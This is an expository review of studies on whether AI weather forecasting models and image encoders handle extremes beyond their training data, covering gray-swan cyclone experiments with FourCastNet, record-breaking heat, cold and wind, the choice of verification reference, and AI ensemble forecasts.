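A saturated pixel has the same value for any fire above the sensor's limit, so no encoder can recover the fire's intensity from that pixel alone. A model could still estimate intensity by counting saturated pixels, since larger fires usually saturate more of them. That rule would work for fires that spread as they intensify but fail for small, very intense ones. A fair test of an encoder would therefore score saturated and unsaturated fires separately and count only errors on the unsaturated ones against it.

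Tree height is a less clear case. A photograph from above shows the crowns but often not the ground, so a model has to infer height from crown size, texture and shadow. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 40 m tree on open, level ground casts a 40 m shadow. In a closed forest, the shadow falls on the surrounding crowns, so it shows only how much taller the tree is than its neighbours. A closed forest 30 m high can therefore look much like one 45 m high.

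Tree-height labels are better than those for cyclones, because airborne lidar measures height by timing laser pulses reflected from the crowns and the ground. A readout on a frozen DINOv3 encoder might still underestimate the tallest trees. If it does so only in closed forest, the images probably lack the information needed to estimate height there. If it also fails on isolated trees with visible shadows, the cause could be the encoder or a shortage of tall trees in the training data. As with storms, training a network directly on the same images can help to show which is responsible.

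### Weather models without the strongest storms

AI weather models take in pressure, temperature, wind and other quantities at grid points around the globe and predict the same quantities some hours later. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Because these models don't have to infer the physical state from an image, a misleading cloud pattern can't cause their errors, but the errors can show how a network behaves when conditions are rarer or stronger than those in its training data.

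Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, with five random starts for each version. They then tested it on all 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023.

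| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, sparing all strong storms | About the same |
| Every global snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa (also 25%) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for storms in one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

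ERA5's grid is too coarse to fully capture a cyclone's centre, so a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 corresponds roughly to Category 5. Removing everything below 988 hPa excludes Categories 3 to 5.

One example is Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day in 2023. When the training data included strong storms, almost all of the 255 forecasts for Lee had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without those storms, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days. The pattern was similar across the 20 storms. When a forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms weakened it towards the range in its training data.

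The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The model could also still produce low pressures, because its training data contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, their pressure and wind are much less closely linked, and they didn't help the model forecast tropical cyclones.

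Global accuracy, storm tracks and forecasts of weaker cyclones were about as good as before, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem. The failure is strong evidence that FourCastNet did not learn a rule from weak cyclones that also holds for strong ones. But the missing data are part of the cause, because a rule under which tropical storms stop intensifying near 988 hPa fits the reduced training set as well as the true physics does.

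### Storms seen elsewhere

The versions trained without strong storms from one basin did much better. When the western Pacific's strong storms were removed from the training data, FourCastNet forecast 3 of the 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the full version did. The inputs implicitly contain the location, so the network could have learned that storms in that region never become strong. It largely didn't, which suggests it learned something about strong cyclones in general. Sun and colleagues suspect it still trailed the full version because it had fewer strong storms to learn from.

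*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a later study by the same group, examines the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted it well. A likely explanation is that the training data included similar weather systems in other regions, hence "translocation" in the title. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with ocean basins because it covers only one event, but the two results agree.

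Yao and colleagues reported a similar pattern for frozen image encoders, but similar labels and saturated images could explain much of it. Sun and colleagues' experiment has neither problem, so it is better evidence that how well a model transfers to new places is a poor predictor of how it will handle greater intensities.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forces in the forecast storms were nearly in balance, as they should be above the lowest layer of air. This balance held at every distance from the centre in the ERA5 storms, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms.

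The coarse grid can't explain the failure, because the ERA5 fields satisfy the balance. Missing data can't fully explain it either, since the full version also failed. Of the weather-model results here, this one points most directly to physical structure that the network did not learn. It also shows that a model can forecast a storm's pressure fairly well without forecasting winds consistent with that pressure.

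Part of the imbalance may come from averaging over possible storms, because the centrifugal force grows with the square of the wind speed. If winds of 30 and 50 m/s are equally likely at some distance from the centre, the average wind is 40 m/s. The square of that average is 1,600, but the average of the two squares is 1,700, so the average of two balanced storms is slightly out of balance.

### Record heat, cold and wind

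Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on record heat, cold and wind. For each point on the ERA5 grid and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. They collected every value in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for thousands of heat records.

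One study compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Across all weather, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in short-range forecasts.

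The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which events broke the old record, while those of HRES grew much less or not at all. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

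Testing only on records that occurred favours a model that forecasts too many records, because its false alarms don't count. The researchers therefore also selected cases in which the forecast exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

### Why an average misses extremes

The AI models in that comparison each produce a single forecast. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and the average is rarely extreme. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that we should therefore expect larger errors on larger records, even from a perfect forecast of the average.

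Suppose that, given everything known two days ahead, tomorrow week's temperature in some town has a normal distribution with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The old record is 39 °C. The best forecast of the average is 36 °C. Over many days with this same outlook, the results would be:

| Temperature exceeds | Share of days | Average temperature on those days | Error of the 36 °C forecast |
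|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 6.7% | 39.9 °C | 3.9 °C |
| 41 °C | 0.6% | 41.6 °C | 5.6 °C |
| 43 °C | 0.02% | 43.5 °C | 7.5 °C |

The forecast has no ceiling and could not be better, but its error still grows steadily because each row keeps only the days that turned out hotter than expected. A forecast of the average would also never predict a record in this town. An ensemble (a set of forecasts of different possible outcomes) could give the right probability by putting 6.7% of its members above 39 °C, even though most members would miss the record.

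Predicting an average can also cause errors in storm tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks in 2020–2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. If a storm is equally likely to turn north or continue west, the average track lies between the two and is wrong either way. This may explain some of the errors, though a shortage of sudden turns in the training data could also contribute.

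Selecting the hottest days explains why errors grow, and averaging explains why the AI models forecast few records, but neither explains why HRES underestimated the records by less than the AI models did in Zhang and colleagues' results. Each HRES forecast is one possible outcome rather than an average, so HRES should forecast roughly the right number of records. But if it had the same information as the AI models, its forecasts on the record days in the example would also average 36 °C, and its average error would grow in the same way.

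Averaging doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' main result either. They trained every version of FourCastNet the same way, and the versions whose training data included strong storms did forecast pressures below 970 hPa.

### Which data count as the truth

Part of HRES's advantage comes from the data used to check the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting states, which ECMWF produces by fitting the model to new observations. They also checked versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against those starting states, and HRES again performed better. That comparison may favour HRES, because its forecasts and the reference come from the same model.

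Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and measured every model against both references. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors two days ahead, on the same set of ERA5 records:

| Records and model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
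| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, switching the reference between ERA5 and the HRES starting states reverses the ranking, although the forecasts and the selected records are the same. The reversal also occurs when all weather is included, so it isn't specific to extremes. The two references often differ on whether a record occurred. ERA5 shows a heat record at 7,754 combinations of point and time, but the HRES starting states exceed the old record at only 2,548 of them.

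For wind, HRES has the smaller error on observed records against both references, so this part of Zhang and colleagues' finding is more robust. However, when both GraphCast and HRES forecast a wind record, GraphCast was closer to ERA5, and the two had nearly equal errors against the other reference.

Two further studies separate the information in a forecast from its calibration, meaning how well its values match what usually follows. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES and the AI models contain similar amounts of information about extremes. HRES forecasts records much more often, so it does well on scores that mainly penalise misses and badly on those that mainly penalise false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates all the models in the same way before comparing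 them. GraphCast and FuXi are then the most informative in most settings, including at thresholds that correspond to records. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that this recalibration uses the test data, so a forecaster might not achieve the same gain on future records.

Together, these studies provide little evidence of a structural failure on temperature records. The evidence is stronger for wind, but the ranking still depends on which cases a researcher selects.

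### Probabilities beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues then tested AI ensembles directly. They compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on new records over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead. One of their scores measures how well the forecast probabilities match the outcome beyond the old record u:

∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz, taken over all z above u.

For a heat record, F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z. H(z) is 0 when z is below the observed temperature and 1 otherwise. A lower score is better. The average covers every case, including those with no record, so exaggerating the chance of extremes cannot improve a model's score.

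Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than IFS-ENS on temperature, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Three of the four were 16% to 19% better on wind. The fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. The advantage generally shrank at longer lead times, and for heat ten days ahead it was only 2% to 10%.

The researchers also raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on the usual year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 of the observed values over land were that extreme, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. IFS-ENS also gave such heat about eight times too much probability, so much of the gain came from avoiding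 its false alarms.

When heat beyond this threshold did occur, WeatherNext 2, another Google DeepMind model, scored 18% worse than IFS-ENS for its full range of forecast temperatures. When cold beyond the same threshold occurred, WeatherNext 2 did much better, with an average error score beyond the threshold of 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for IFS-ENS. The evidence that AI ensembles forecast the extremes themselves better is therefore stronger for cold than for heat.

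ERA5 could give the AI models an unfair advantage, because they learned from it and it also defines the old records. When scored against the HRES starting states instead, three of the four models generally lost their advantage near the heat record but mostly regained it further beyond. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used weather station measurements for a more independent check in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They found that AI ensembles clearly outperformed the ECMWF ensemble on extreme heat, including records, in every region and at every lead time tested, even after they statistically corrected the ECMWF forecasts. The AI models also missed fewer records.

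These results are good evidence that forecasts are not generally capped at the local record. They do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because a local record isn't necessarily new to a model trained on the whole globe. For example, 40 °C was a record for the United Kingdom in 2022 but is common in hotter countries. The ensembles may be transferring what they learned elsewhere, as FourCastNet did between ocean basins.

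### Forecasts of 178 cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For the 125 storms from 2021–2023, they used versions of GenCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For the other 53, from 2025, they used FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and a version of GenCast, both trained further on the HRES starting states.

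For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, FGN assigned more probability to the storm's true position than IFS-ENS did. It also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times. Even after later training on HRES data, their wind and pressure values stayed close to those of ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of the models' underestimation came from ERA5.

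Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether stronger winds went with lower pressures. The rank correlation between a storm's highest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the HRES starting states. FGN's training scores each variable and location separately, so it did not directly reward this relation. The researchers reasonably conclude that errors in intensity are distinct from errors in how wind and pressure vary together.

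This correlation is a very weak test of the relationship between wind and pressure in the strongest storms. If wind and pressure had exactly matching ranks, randomly reordering the pressures among the strongest 5% of cases would weaken the rank correlation by only about 0.0001. The test also doesn't measure how much wind goes with a given pressure, as the balance in Sun and colleagues' study did. A model could therefore pass Chalumeau and colleagues' test and fail Sun and colleagues' test.

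The intensity results also cover many hours when the storms were not extreme. The forecasts began before the storms became strong and ran for 15 days, by which time most had faded. In the 2025 reference data, the maximum wind around a storm averaged 19.5 m/s, well below the hurricane threshold of about 33 m/s. The models were also trained on data that included strong cyclones. The study is good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast where a cyclone will go, but it doesn't test whether they can extrapolate to intensities beyond those in their training data.

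### Better data and better physics

Weak cyclones in AI forecasts could come from the coarse grid or from training data that make storms too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as gridded weather data. Its input grid is even coarser than that of the usual global models, yet it forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model with a much finer grid. A coarse input grid therefore does not prevent good intensity forecasts, and training data probably explain much of the weakness of the winds in other AI models. The result doesn't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its database.

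More complete data can make a model behave more physically without making it more accurate. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ERA5 to predict the weather backwards in time. It had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward counterpart had useful skill up to 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based model run backwards fails quickly, because friction and mixing erase differences that the backward calculation would have to restore. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow very rapidly from small scales to large ones.

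The researchers attribute both results to training data that leave out small and fast processes. In a simple simulated system, they trained the same type of network on either the large-scale variables alone or the complete data. The network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors and failed when run backwards, as it should, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its version with a 24-hour step had useful skill for 9.3 days, while the version with a one-hour step behaved more like a physics-based model but had useful skill for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which may explain part of its loss of skill. Still, the experiments suggest that forecast accuracy is a poor measure of how much physics a weather model has learned.

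Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, report more success with unseen extremes. Their model, StormGen, generates possible rainfall over southeast Texas from the first hours of a storm. They trained it without 96 periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak.

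This task differs from the one FourCastNet failed. The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict one from the early rain. They also removed extreme combinations from the training data, which may still have included storms that were either very long or very intense. The result shows that a generative model can produce plausible storms beyond the combinations in its training data, which is useful for planning flood defences, but it doesn't show that the model could have warned of Harvey.

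A closer test would repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment with an ensemble model such as FGN. Researchers would remove every strong tropical cyclone from all its training data and measure how often its ensemble members reached 970 hPa as a Category 5 storm developed. If the model gave such storms a fair probability, FourCastNet's failure would reflect its training method. If almost no members reached that pressure, while a version trained with the strong storms gave them a fair probability, the network would again have failed to learn a rule from weaker storms that also holds for stronger ones.
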